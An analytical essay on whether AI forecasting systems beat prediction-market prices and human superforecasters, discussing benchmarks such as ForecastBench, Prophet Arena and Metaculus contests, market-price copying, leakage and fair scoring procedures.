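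This explanation works better for elections than for secret decisions. The day before the February 2026 strike on Iran, the market price was only 7 cents, more because of hidden facts than because of chance. Trained humans forecasting from public sources were far less accurate than chance alone would have allowed.

The prediction could still be right about strikes for a different reason. An AI system and a team of humans who read the same public sources lack the same hidden facts, and chance affects them equally. The AI can be more accurate only by making smaller mistakes with public information. The prediction therefore depends on how large the humans' mistakes are, which we can't determine from the randomness of events or the profits of insiders.

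In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves says he thinks forecasting has little room to improve and expects AI to become only slightly better than the best humans. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than that of very simple statistical models in sports, and 6% smaller for film revenues. He compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather, but the comparison doesn't fit secret decisions, because some people already know what was decided.

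The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees and puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will go far beyond top humans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he writes that professional forecasters answering mostly geopolitical questions on the site Metaculus beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.13 Brier points. In Reeves's sports data, the markets' advantage was only 0.04. He concludes that geopolitics is much more predictable than sport.

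That comparison is weaker than it looks. If only 14% of the geopolitical questions turned out Yes, someone who forecast 14% every time would also beat the 50% forecast by 0.13, with no resolution. A fairer comparison would use the actual frequency of Yes answers as the baseline. Even then, it would show how much uncertainty the professionals had removed, but not whether the remaining uncertainty came from chance, hidden facts or their own mistakes.

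Alexander also estimates the possible gains by analogy with past advances, including computer chess. If a market gives 50% to an event that will happen, he expects the best possible AI to give it 54% to 62% on average. He presents these figures as rough estimates, and the range is wide mostly because people know little about how much human error remains.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their prediction is imprecise, because they aren't sure how much to allow for humans' poor calibration. Murphy's decomposition offers a way to work this out. Researchers could recalibrate both the AI and the humans using their earlier forecasts, as Foster and Hart describe, and then compare the two on new questions. If the AI's lead disappeared, it would have come from humans' miscalibration, which they can correct with a simple table. If the lead survived, the AI would be getting more out of the public evidence.

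The results so far are compatible with the prediction. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that professionals were ahead of the best AI systems in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, but by a margin far too small to be significant. We would expect rough equality if humans are near the limit, but also if AI is still improving and is just now passing them. Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) that the answer should be decisive within two years.

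The cleanest test of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about chance would use questions whose answers nobody could yet know. Elections qualify, but there are too few of them, so researchers would also need parliamentary votes, negotiations and other events that remain undecided until late. A large AI lead on secret decisions would instead suggest that the AI had found public traces of the secrets, perhaps in flight records or shipping data, that the human forecasters missed.

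## Do AI forecasters beat market prices, in accuracy or in money?

In most tests against large prediction markets, AI forecasters have been about as accurate as the market price or slightly less accurate. Their financial results vary much more. Six well-known models lost between 16% and 31% of their money on Kalshi in early 2026, while start-up founders reported large profits there from their own AI systems. A trader who is less accurate than the market overall can still make money by skipping the questions on which the market price is more accurate.

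### How the AIA Forecaster works

The hedge fund Bridgewater published one of the most detailed tests in November 2025. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

Ten agents, each a separate run of the model, first research the question. Each one searches for news, uses the results to decide what to search for next, and then gives a probability and its reasoning. Ten agents are better than one because a single run can miss an important article or rely on a misleading historical comparison.

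A supervisor agent then reads the ten lines of reasoning and looks for disagreements, such as different figures for how often similar events have happened. It runs its own searches to settle them and proposes a new probability. The system uses this number only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change, and otherwise keeps the average of the ten. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts and chose a number without searching did worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

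The last step is a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which moves the forecast away from 50%:

corrected odds = (original odds)^1.73

This correction has the same form as Le's equation for Kalshi prices. It turns a forecast of 60% into 67%, and 70% into 81%. It helps because language models tend to hedge. For example, o3 estimated that a long-standing swimming record had about a 0.13% chance of being broken in any given week, but still cut its forecast that the record would last the month from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.

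On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, a single agent had a Brier score of 0.118 and the average of ten scored 0.114. The supervisor improved this to 0.1125, and the full system with the correction scored 0.108. The supervisor's contribution is the least certain, because on a harder set of questions the system scored slightly worse with a supervisor (0.126) than without one (0.124).

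### The AIA Forecaster against the price

That harder set came from 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025. Alur and colleagues left out markets that had been open for less than a week or had traded fewer than 5,000 contracts. They asked for a forecast at five dates in each market, for a total of 1,610 questions. The table also shows two smaller tests.

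| Brier score | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Market price | Blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid markets, April–May 2025 | 1,610 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Easier set, from ForecastBench | 76 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Live test, August 2025 | 64 | 0.100 | 0.111 | |

In the liquid markets, the price was more accurate by 0.015, just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.057). But a weighted average of the AI's forecast and the price was more accurate than either alone. The researchers chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score, which were about a third for the AI and two thirds for the price. The margin of error for the AI's share ran from 12% to 47%. They scored each question with weights fitted to the other questions, so the improvement doesn't come from fitting the weights to the answers.

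Benter combined his racing model with the public odds for the same reason. A little algebra shows why a less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one. If the AI scores A, the market scores M, and the AI gets weight w, then

blend's score = wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

where D is the average squared difference between the forecast and the price. Without the last term, the blend would score about 0.116, worse than the price alone. For it to score 0.106, D must be about 0.043, which means that the forecast and the price typically differed by about 21 percentage points. So the AI wasn't just copying the price, and some of its errors cancelled the market's.

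The AI therefore added information to the market price but was not more accurate than the price. It is less clear how much of that information was about the events themselves. Political prices tend to stay too close to 50%, and the AIA Forecaster's last step pushes its forecasts away from 50%, so a blend of the two could improve on the price partly by correcting a known bias. Comparing the blend with a price recalibrated to correct that bias would show how much of the gain remained. Leakage could also have contributed, since the system searched the web for past events.

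The result on the easier set is limited evidence that the AI beats the market. The AI scored 0.075 there with access to the market price and 0.085 without it, both better than the market's 0.097, but the set had only 76 questions. A group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had a similar lead over the price on these questions, with a p-value of 0.07. Some of the prices also came from sites such as Metaculus, where nobody stakes real money. The best blend of the AI's forecast and the price gave the AI 87% of the weight, but the price may still have been informative, because the AI had already used it.

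The live test ruled out leakage because nobody knew the answers yet. On each night from August 15 to 21, 2025, the system forecast 250 open markets without seeing their prices, and 64 markets had closed by August 26. The AI's lead of 0.011 on those 64 could easily be chance. The standard error for a sample of 64 is about 0.018, estimated from the p-value in the liquid markets and treating those 322 markets as independent. An AI that was actually 0.015 worse than the market would come out this far ahead about one time in 14. Detecting a true lead of 0.011 would take roughly 700 markets.

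The sample is large enough to show that search matters. Without search, the system scored 0.361 on the same 64 markets, far worse than it would have scored by always answering 50%.

### Prophet Arena

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from Kalshi. A search agent built on GPT-4o collects news about each event, and every model receives the same articles along with the question and the current market price.

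The results cover 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, and 76% of them were in sports. In the last column, a bettor puts $1 into every market, on whichever side is better value according to the model.

| | Brier score | Returned per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.88 |
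| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.81 |

GPT-5 scored slightly better than the market, but the margin of error on each score is about 0.006, so they effectively tied. GPT-5 had also seen the market price. In a smaller experiment on 100 events, models given only the price did nearly as well on average as models also given the news. GPT-5 was better calibrated than the market, so its small lead may have come from adjusting the prices rather than from learning much about the events.

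Timing also affected the comparison. Several models were more accurate than the market long before the event, but the market was more accurate in the last few hours. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts from the final three hours to compare the models' reasoning rather than their access to breaking news. That is sensible for ranking models, but it removes the period in which the market did best.

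Every model in the table lost money, partly because of the betting rule. It bets a dollar whether the model disagrees with the price a little or a lot, whereas a real trader would stay out when the two almost agree. Gu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Prophet Arena, later tried several staking rules on thousands of AI forecasts. Better accuracy reliably led to profit only when the stake depended on the size of the disagreement.

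The benchmark now includes newer models. Lightning Rod's *how we built the number 1 ai forecaster* reports that the company's Foresight V3 model took first place, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. That ranking compares models with one another, so it doesn't show that Foresight V3 beat the market price.

### Tests of newer models

Models from 2026 have not clearly overtaken the market either. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models could see the market price, every model's forecasts moved toward it but did not reliably beat it. The researchers concluded that such a test measures copying, and they hid the price in their main experiments.

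*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents with betting odds on all 104 matches of the tournament. The market scored 0.469 and the best agent 0.471. These scores are higher than the others here, probably because they add up the errors for a win, a draw and a loss. The agents could search the web, and most of their forecasts stayed close to the odds. The Gemini agent rarely cited the odds, and its forecasts differed from them the most.

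The most recent test, *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), hid the market price from the models. Tao, Li and Fan collected 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and had scored 144 of them by publication in November. They chose markets that would close within two weeks and left out any priced below 10% or above 90%. Every two days they ran searches on each open question and saved the results. The models later read these results in order, as if forecasting at the time. All the models trailed the market, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

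The questions were hard for the market as well. Its opening prices scored 0.215, only 0.035 better than always answering 50%. Switching search services changed a model's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models.

Tao and colleagues also examined the cases in which a model was furthest behind the market. Public information that the model had missed explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the information it had. Traders may therefore be ahead because they found an article that the AI's searches didn't return, so the market's lead is not by itself evidence of insiders. But an analysis like this can only identify missing information that somebody published, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap came from facts that only insiders knew.

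Better models don't necessarily make up for poor information. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the overall frequency of Yes. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. These results help explain why accuracy depends so much on search, though Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with market prices.

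ForecastGym used a simple agent that couldn't run its own searches, so a more elaborate system like Bridgewater's might have done better with the same models. It also tests models only on questions that opened after their release, so it includes no model released after mid-September 2026.

### Six models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. They were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7 and two versions of Grok 4. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the latest prices and the state of its account, and could search the web, write notes for later and trade. It could put no more than 15% of its account into one market.

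All six models lost money on Kalshi, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8% and averaging 22.6%. They also traded on Polymarket from February 9 and lost only 1.1% on average there.

On Kalshi, the models could trade only in a fixed list of 29 series of contracts, which covered stock indices, cryptocurrencies, the weather, politics, entertainment, sports and AI. On Polymarket, they could search the whole exchange for opportunities. Their smaller losses on Polymarket fit the idea that choosing markets matters, but don't prove it. The Polymarket test lasted half as long, the events were different, and the exchanges charge different fees. The models may also have lost less partly because they traded less.

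Costs could explain much of the loss on Kalshi. The models bought at whatever price was available immediately, so they paid the spread and the taker's fee, which is 3.5% of the price for a 50-cent contract. A trader with no advantage who put the whole account into such contracts seven times in a row would expect to lose about 21% to fees alone. To leave a position early, a model had to buy the opposite side, paying the spread and the fee again.

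Prediction Arena tested forecasting, staking and timing together, so we can't tell from its results how good the models' forecasts were. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) makes this point and instead tests trading rules with the forecasts held fixed. Prediction Arena's six accounts also traded the same series for eight weeks, so their results are far from independent. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6% in simulated trading on Polymarket, but only over three days.

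### $35 into $2 million

At a prediction market conference in 2026, a founder of Preseen told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A founder of FutureSearch said that his company was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in July that he believed them.

Luck alone could explain the first story, but that is unlikely. If every bet were fair and free of costs, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million would be at most about 1 in 57,000 (35 divided by 2 million), however the bettor sized the bets. The large exchanges have far more than 57,000 customers, although few of them would keep risking everything they had won.

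We are also more likely to hear from the owners of winning models, which can make AI trading look more profitable than it is. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports on 11 contests in which AI models traded in financial markets. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two.

Preseen does have other evidence of skill. Its AI came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions in which bots compete with strong human forecasters. De Neufville, who works with the company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he now considers the best AI forecasters close to the best humans, whereas a year earlier he thought they were well behind. But a Preseen bot was only 40th partway through the summer tournament, so luck plays a large part. These tournaments also compare forecasters with each other, not with market prices.

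### How some AI traders could profit while others lose

The AIA Forecaster's results show how a forecaster that is less accurate than the market might still make money. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents and the AI gives the event a 60% chance. Giving the AI's forecast a third of the weight, as in Bridgewater's blend, puts the chance at about 46.7%. If the best offer is 42 cents and the fee is 1.7 cents, the contract costs 43.7 cents, which leaves an expected profit of 3 cents. If the AI's forecast were 50%, the blended estimate would be 43.3%, and buying at that cost would lose money on average. A trader using this approach skips most small disagreements with the market, while Prophet Arena's betting rule requires a bet on all of them.

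AI systems also work faster and cover more markets than people. Alexander points out that a skilled person may need hours to find a mispriced market and work out a probability, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week.

On paper, a trader could turn $35 into $2 million with an expected profit of only 3 cents on each 44-cent contract. With full Kelly stakes, each bet would increase the trader's money by about 0.18% on average, so the 57,000-fold increase would take about 6,000 bets, or 200 a week for seven months.

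In practice, the amount available to trade would limit the size of these bets. Kelly staking puts about 5% of the account on each one, which is less than $2 at the start but more than $50,000 once the account reaches $1 million. Few mispriced contracts have that much on offer within 3 cents of the price. Growth must therefore have slowed as the account got bigger, and the early gains must have been larger or more frequent than in this example. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his success, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and competitors with similar systems had arrived.

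Limited capacity helps reconcile the stories of profit with the accuracy tests. A few thousand dollars of mispricing in an obscure market can multiply a small account, but it hardly affects market prices' average Brier score over a thousand questions. Limited capacity also means that a system that made money in early 2026 may not a year later, even if its forecasts are just as good.

Gu and colleagues ran an AI agent on Kalshi with real money for a month, basing its stakes on how far its forecasts differed from the market price. They called the returns very encouraging but preliminary. The test was short, and one of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm.

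### Questions that insiders could answer

None of these studies gives separate scores for questions that insiders could answer and questions they couldn't. Some sort questions by subject, but a category such as politics mixes elections with appointments that an official may already have decided.

The omission matters because, as in the earlier example of 1,000 events, a few questions could produce the market's whole lead. Suppose insiders had pushed the price to 95% before an event that happened, while the AI gave it 10%. If this occurred in six of Bridgewater's 322 markets, on all five dates, it would account for the entire gap of 0.015. There is no evidence that this happened, and the ForecastGym analysis suggests that missed public information is often the reason, but the average scores are compatible with either explanation.

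FutureSearch tries to avoid insiders when it looks for mispriced markets on Kalshi. An AI screen first rejects questions that insiders could probably answer, such as who wins a reality show that has already been filmed or whether a celebrity will attend an event. Another screen removes sports and cryptocurrency, where specialist traders have better data. The system also skips markets that close within ten days, because insiders and close observers have the biggest advantage shortly before a market closes. Six research agents then study each remaining question. Three model runs each give a probability, and the system takes the median.

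FutureSearch published the 30 largest disagreements between its AI and market prices from a run on February 26, 2026. The largest was over whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches that month. The market price implied a 6% chance, while the AI forecast 45%. With only two days of the month left, traders could count almost all the launches, so the AI was probably wrong. A rule that bets the most on the largest disagreement would have put the most money on this question. FutureSearch says its staff read the research behind a surprising forecast instead of simply accepting the number.

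Another question on the list was whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's leader in 2026. The market gave this a 56% chance and the AI gave it 42%. A strike killed him two days later. Traders may have reached the higher figure from public signs of a coming war, and one question can't show whether the price contained inside information. But the insider screen had not excluded the question, even though its answer could by then depend on a military plan that some people already knew about.

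## How can an AI's forecasts be scored fairly when a market price exists?

The fairest way is to have the AI forecast every question twice, first without the market price and then with it, and to compare both forecasts with the price at the same moment. The first forecast shows what the AI can work out on its own, while the second shows whether it can improve on what traders already know.

Published scores often mix an AI's own forecasting skill with the information in the market price. The best-known claim that AI has caught up with top human forecasters comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that gives forecasters a market price along with each market question. About three quarters of the entries on its leaderboard would have done at least as well on those questions by copying that price.

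### The parity claim

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Metaculus, the play-money site Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Scores on its Brier Index run from 0 to 100. According to Epoch AI, 100 is perfect and an uninformed guess scores 50.

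In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which the Institute said no AI had done before. The Institute thought this significant because market questions often need judgment about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up many figures.

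Cassi and the superforecasters were "statistically indistinguishable", meaning that the comparison did not detect a difference between them (p = 0.41). This doesn't show that they are equally good, because a small enough test would fail to separate even a good forecaster from a mediocre one. The Institute was careful to write that the results fit parity better than outperformance.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected the same month in *Not So Fast* that the human scores all came from July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and update them. It also objected that nobody had checked whether the top AI systems were forecasting independently or repackaging market prices. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had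 a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had raised the opposite complaint about the human baseline. The benchmark compares one AI with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. Both complaints are reasonable, but the reader's applies less to Cassi's system because it combines several models.

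New human forecasts would be stronger evidence than this argument. The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans.

### What copying the price earns

A pseudonymous writer then worked out, from ForecastBench's published code and data, how well a forecaster would do by simply handing back the price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains that the scoring of market questions on the main leaderboard starts by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on the same questions. It then converts the difference d into an index:

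index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

C, the average squared error of the market price over all the market questions, was 0.0769 in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 settled market questions, and the price scored 0.1003 on the same questions, so their d is −0.0173 and their index is 75.6.

Someone who copies the market price should have a d of zero and an index of 72.3. But the price shown to forecasters is ten days older than the one ForecastBench uses for scoring, which is from the day forecasts are due. Over 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Copying the shown price therefore scores 0.0076 worse than the newer price and gives an index of 70.93.

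| | Brier Index, market questions | Equivalent C + d |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the shown price | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The first two rows come from ForecastBench's own experiment, which gives its models the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, the models did little better than someone who always answers 50%. Seeing the price improved their scores in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points, but they still scored lower than they would have by repeating it, because their adjustments made the forecasts worse on average.

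The index also moves when nobody's forecasts have changed. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported April scores on market questions of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts from 2024 and their d of −0.0173 were unchanged. The market questions had become harder, which raised C by 37% in four months. Comparing the superforecasters' 80.3 from April with Cassi's 76.6 from August would therefore wrongly put the superforecasters ahead. Dominus recommends quoting d itself and showing the score for copying on the leaderboard, which seems right and would take the Institute almost no work.

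### Did anyone beat the price?

Dominus tested 527 forecasters that each had at least 50 settled market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

The correction matters because, even if all 527 forecasters were exactly as accurate as the price, about 13 would appear to beat it by luck at the usual threshold. Only two came close to significance after the correction. Cassi led the price by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters led it by 0.0173 (p = 0.017).

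Dominus argues that we can judge the superforecasters and Cassi without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, who had been the human benchmark since 2024, but not for Cassi. The Institute named Cassi because it led the rankings, and the August test included the results that had put it there. Picking the leader out of hundreds of entries and then testing it on the same data will exaggerate its skill. A fair test would use only questions that settled after the July announcement.

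Cassi has a good record elsewhere. It was fourth in the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20, according to the leaderboard that de Neufville reproduces. The superforecasters' lead is based on 57 questions they answered on a single day. If several of those questions depended on the same events, the evidence for that lead is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The test was also harder than Dominus describes. It scored forecasters against the price on the due date, which was newer than the price they were shown, whereas Dominus writes that the 442 forecasters lost to the shown price. Someone who copied the shown price on thousands of questions would probably have lost to the newer price, so fewer than 442 may have done worse than the price they saw. By the same reasoning, Cassi's lead over the price it was shown is probably nearer 0.03 than 0.022.

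It is harder to say how many entries simply copy the market price. One anonymous entry gave forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of questions. This suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because about half the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where sensible forecasters will often agree with the market. Outside entrants don't publish what their systems saw, and Dominus claims only that the forecasts resemble prices. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

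### Credit for what insiders know

Anyone who needs the best available probability should look at the market price, as Benter did with the racing odds. But it is unfair to score the resulting forecast as if it were entirely the forecaster's own work.

In the earlier example of 1,000 events, a forecaster with only public information scored 0.090, and the market price scored 0.063 because traders knew some outcomes in advance. A model that copies the price also scores 0.063, and the whole improvement comes from the insiders' information. Someone who saw only the two scores would think the copier was much better at forecasting, even though it may be the same model with one more line in its instructions.

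Subtracting the market's own score, as ForecastBench does, removes that credit from a model that only copies the price, but not all of it from a model that also draws on price movements. Suppose 100 contracts have just jumped from 10 to 40 cents because insiders are buying, and 70 of the events then happen. The price scores 0.30. A model that has learned to answer 70% after such a jump scores 0.21, so it beats the price without any other information about the events. This skill is real and profitable, but it wouldn't help on questions without a market. Fan and colleagues' finding that recent purchases didn't improve forecasts of geopolitical events suggests that such gains may be rare.

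ForecastBench's own models lack the research tools that outside entrants use, so the market price was probably their best source of recent public news too. We therefore can't conclude that most of the 16 points came from insiders. Seeing the price improved these models' scores by 0.133 in the table above. It improved the score of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, which does its own searches, by only 0.010, though on a different and much smaller set of ForecastBench questions. To measure how much the price adds beyond public news, a benchmark would have to test the same model with and without the price, giving it a proper search tool both times.

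Hiding the price creates the reverse problem, because the comparison then blames the model for facts that it had no way of learning.

### A tie on Federal Reserve decisions

An AI that looks up the market's forecast and stays close to it will tie with the market almost by definition, without adding anything. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market. But in explaining its forecast for the April 2026 meeting, the AI said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it had used Polymarket and a tool that calculates probabilities from interest-rate futures.

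The Financial Times concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. That may well be true, but the test gave it few chances to do so. The Federal Reserve decides on rates eight times a year, so the test can only have covered about 14 decisions. Prices shortly before a meeting are also usually right, so even an excellent forecaster could improve on them only slightly.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market* says an earlier Financial Times article found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures in 2024 and 2025. Its favourite example is September 2025, when its forecasters correctly stayed at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, going to 100% improved the squared error by 0.0064, but would have worsened it by 0.154 had there been no cut. Going to 100% therefore improves the average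 score only for forecasters who are right more than 96% of the time, and a single meeting can't show that they are.

Other central banks could supply more decisions. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compares forecasts for 25 meetings of four central banks, using only meetings that both sides had forecast. Matching forecasts this way is good practice, but 25 meetings is still a small sample.

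### A price from the wrong day

ForecastBench's two market prices, taken ten days apart, show how much timing matters. Ten more days of news improved the market's Brier score by 0.0076. If both prices were ideal, that would correspond to a typical price movement of about nine percentage points. An AI as good as the market would lose by 0.0076 if it did its research ten days before the price was recorded, and several of the disputed leads are not much larger.

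The effect is far greater for models that can't search. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 208 questions from Manifold and told them to use only what they had learned in training. The closing price on these questions scored 0.098. Comparing the models with that price is unfair, because traders had news until the markets closed and the models had none after their training data stopped. Douven therefore also looked up the price on each model's cutoff date.

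For GPT-5.4, which Douven lists with a cutoff of September 2024, the market price on that date scored 0.204 and the model scored 0.347. Timing therefore explains about 43% of the gap between the model and the closing price. Even on the earlier date, the market's score was much better than the model's, as was the 0.25 that anyone would get by always answering 50%.

Douven's headline comparison is less informative. The average forecast of all 15 models scored 0.266, against 0.132 for the price in August 2025, the latest cutoff of any model in the group. But roughly three quarters of the questions had already settled by then, so for most questions the "matched" price was just the closing price. Matching also failed for markets that opened after a model's cutoff, so Douven had to use the opening price for those. Even without those markets, the price beat every model.

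Scoring an AI against an outdated market price can make its forecasts look better than they are. If nobody has traded for a week, the last price may be older than the news the AI has just read, and the AI may beat that price only because it has newer information. The midpoint between the current bid and offer is a better benchmark than the last trade, provided that somebody is willing to trade near it.

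### Tests on past events

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test models on questions that have already been settled. The outcome may then leak to the model, either through its training data or through a search that returns a page written or updated after the forecast date.

Douven's models show the first kind clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that settled before its training cutoff, but for only 44% of the later ones. Leakage also distorted comparisons between models. On the full set of questions, the average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the ten large ones (0.345 against 0.254). Much of the large models' apparent skill was probably memory, because the difference shrank to 8.9% (0.340 against 0.312) on 94 questions that settled after every model's cutoff.

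The later questions might have differed in other ways, since Douven had to collect 46 of them separately. But on the 48 from the original set, the gap was 13.4%, still far below 35.8%. These are too few questions to rank individual models reliably, but the drop in the overall gap is hard to explain without leakage.

Recent training can help a model even when it doesn't know the outcome. In a test with past dates, FutureSearch found no sign that Claude Opus 5 had foreknowledge. But the company couldn't rule out that the model directed its research better because its training ended closer to the test dates and it knew more about the news of spring 2026. The models tested had training cutoffs from June 2025 to May 2026, so some of the difference in their performance may reflect how up to date they were.

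Leakage through search can matter even when it is rare. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.12 who comes across the answer to one question in twelve will improve to 0.11. That gain of 0.01 is about as large as many differences in score between AI forecasters and market prices. Only the AI benefits, because a recorded price can't change after its date.

### Metaculus's live contests

Metaculus avoids several of these problems by asking bots and professional forecasters the same questions about the future. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, September 2026) reports the results of the spring contest. Ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' questions, and Metaculus scored both sides on the forecasts that stood when each question closed. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which addresses Good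 Judgment's complaint about superforecasters working alone.

Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots with the best results on questions other than the 99 shared ones. A bot that got into the team by luck would have had to be lucky again to do well on those 99. Dominus's uncorrected test of Cassi lacked this safeguard.

On a question that turns out Yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

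100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score was −20.03. If the professionals gave the right answer a probability of 70%, that score means the bots gave it about 57%. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25 (margin of error −4.87 to 2.37), equivalent to 69.1% against the professionals' 70%. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' "large margin" in July, but that was out of date by the time of these results.

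In the summer contest, which Wilson reported on December 1, the gap fell to 0.26 points (p = 0.935). Despite the smaller gap, this is weaker evidence of parity than the spring result, because the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, compared with less than four in spring. The bots could still have been several points behind or ahead. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

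These contests compare AI with people, so they can't show whether either would beat a market. Market prices could still influence the forecasts. If an exchange listed the same event, bots and professionals could both look up the odds, which would make their forecasts more similar. But the questions came without a price, and many of them, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, required a range of numbers rather than a single probability.

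### A procedure for scoring

A benchmark could combine Metaculus's matched forecasts with ForecastBench's two conditions. It would collect the forecasts like this:

1. Choose open questions and sort them, before anyone forecasts, by who could already know the answer. Secret decisions go in one group, unpublished statistics in another, and questions whose answers nobody can know yet in a third.
2. Let the AI research each question and forecast it without the price. Block exchanges, bookmakers and sites that track odds, and check the AI's notes afterwards for prices quoted in news articles.
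3. Show the price and ask for a second forecast from the same research, so that the price is the only thing that changes.
4. Record the best bid and offer when the research starts and again when it ends. The first price slightly favours the AI and the second slightly favours the market. If the choice changes the result, the result is too fragile to report.

Once the outcomes are known, each question provides three squared errors. Suppose the AI forecasts 40% without seeing the market price, the price is 20%, the AI revises its forecast to 25% after seeing it, and the event doesn't happen. The errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.0625. The AI's first forecast was worse than the price by 0.12. Seeing the price improved the forecast by 0.0975, but it was still 0.0225 worse than copying the price. Averaged over many questions, these differences measure three things that a single leaderboard score combines: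 how the AI's own research compares with the market, how much seeing the price helps, and whether the final forecast beats copying the price.

If the second forecast beats the price, the researchers should also compare it with a price corrected for known biases, using corrections estimated from earlier markets. A blend like the one Alur and colleagues tested can reveal information in the first forecast even when that forecast loses to the price. Murphy's decomposition can show whether a lead comes from calibration or resolution.

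The differences need to be paired, meaning that the researchers subtract the two squared errors on each question before averaging. Pairing removes most of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of independent questions must be about

n = (2.8 × standard deviation of the paired differences / true difference)²

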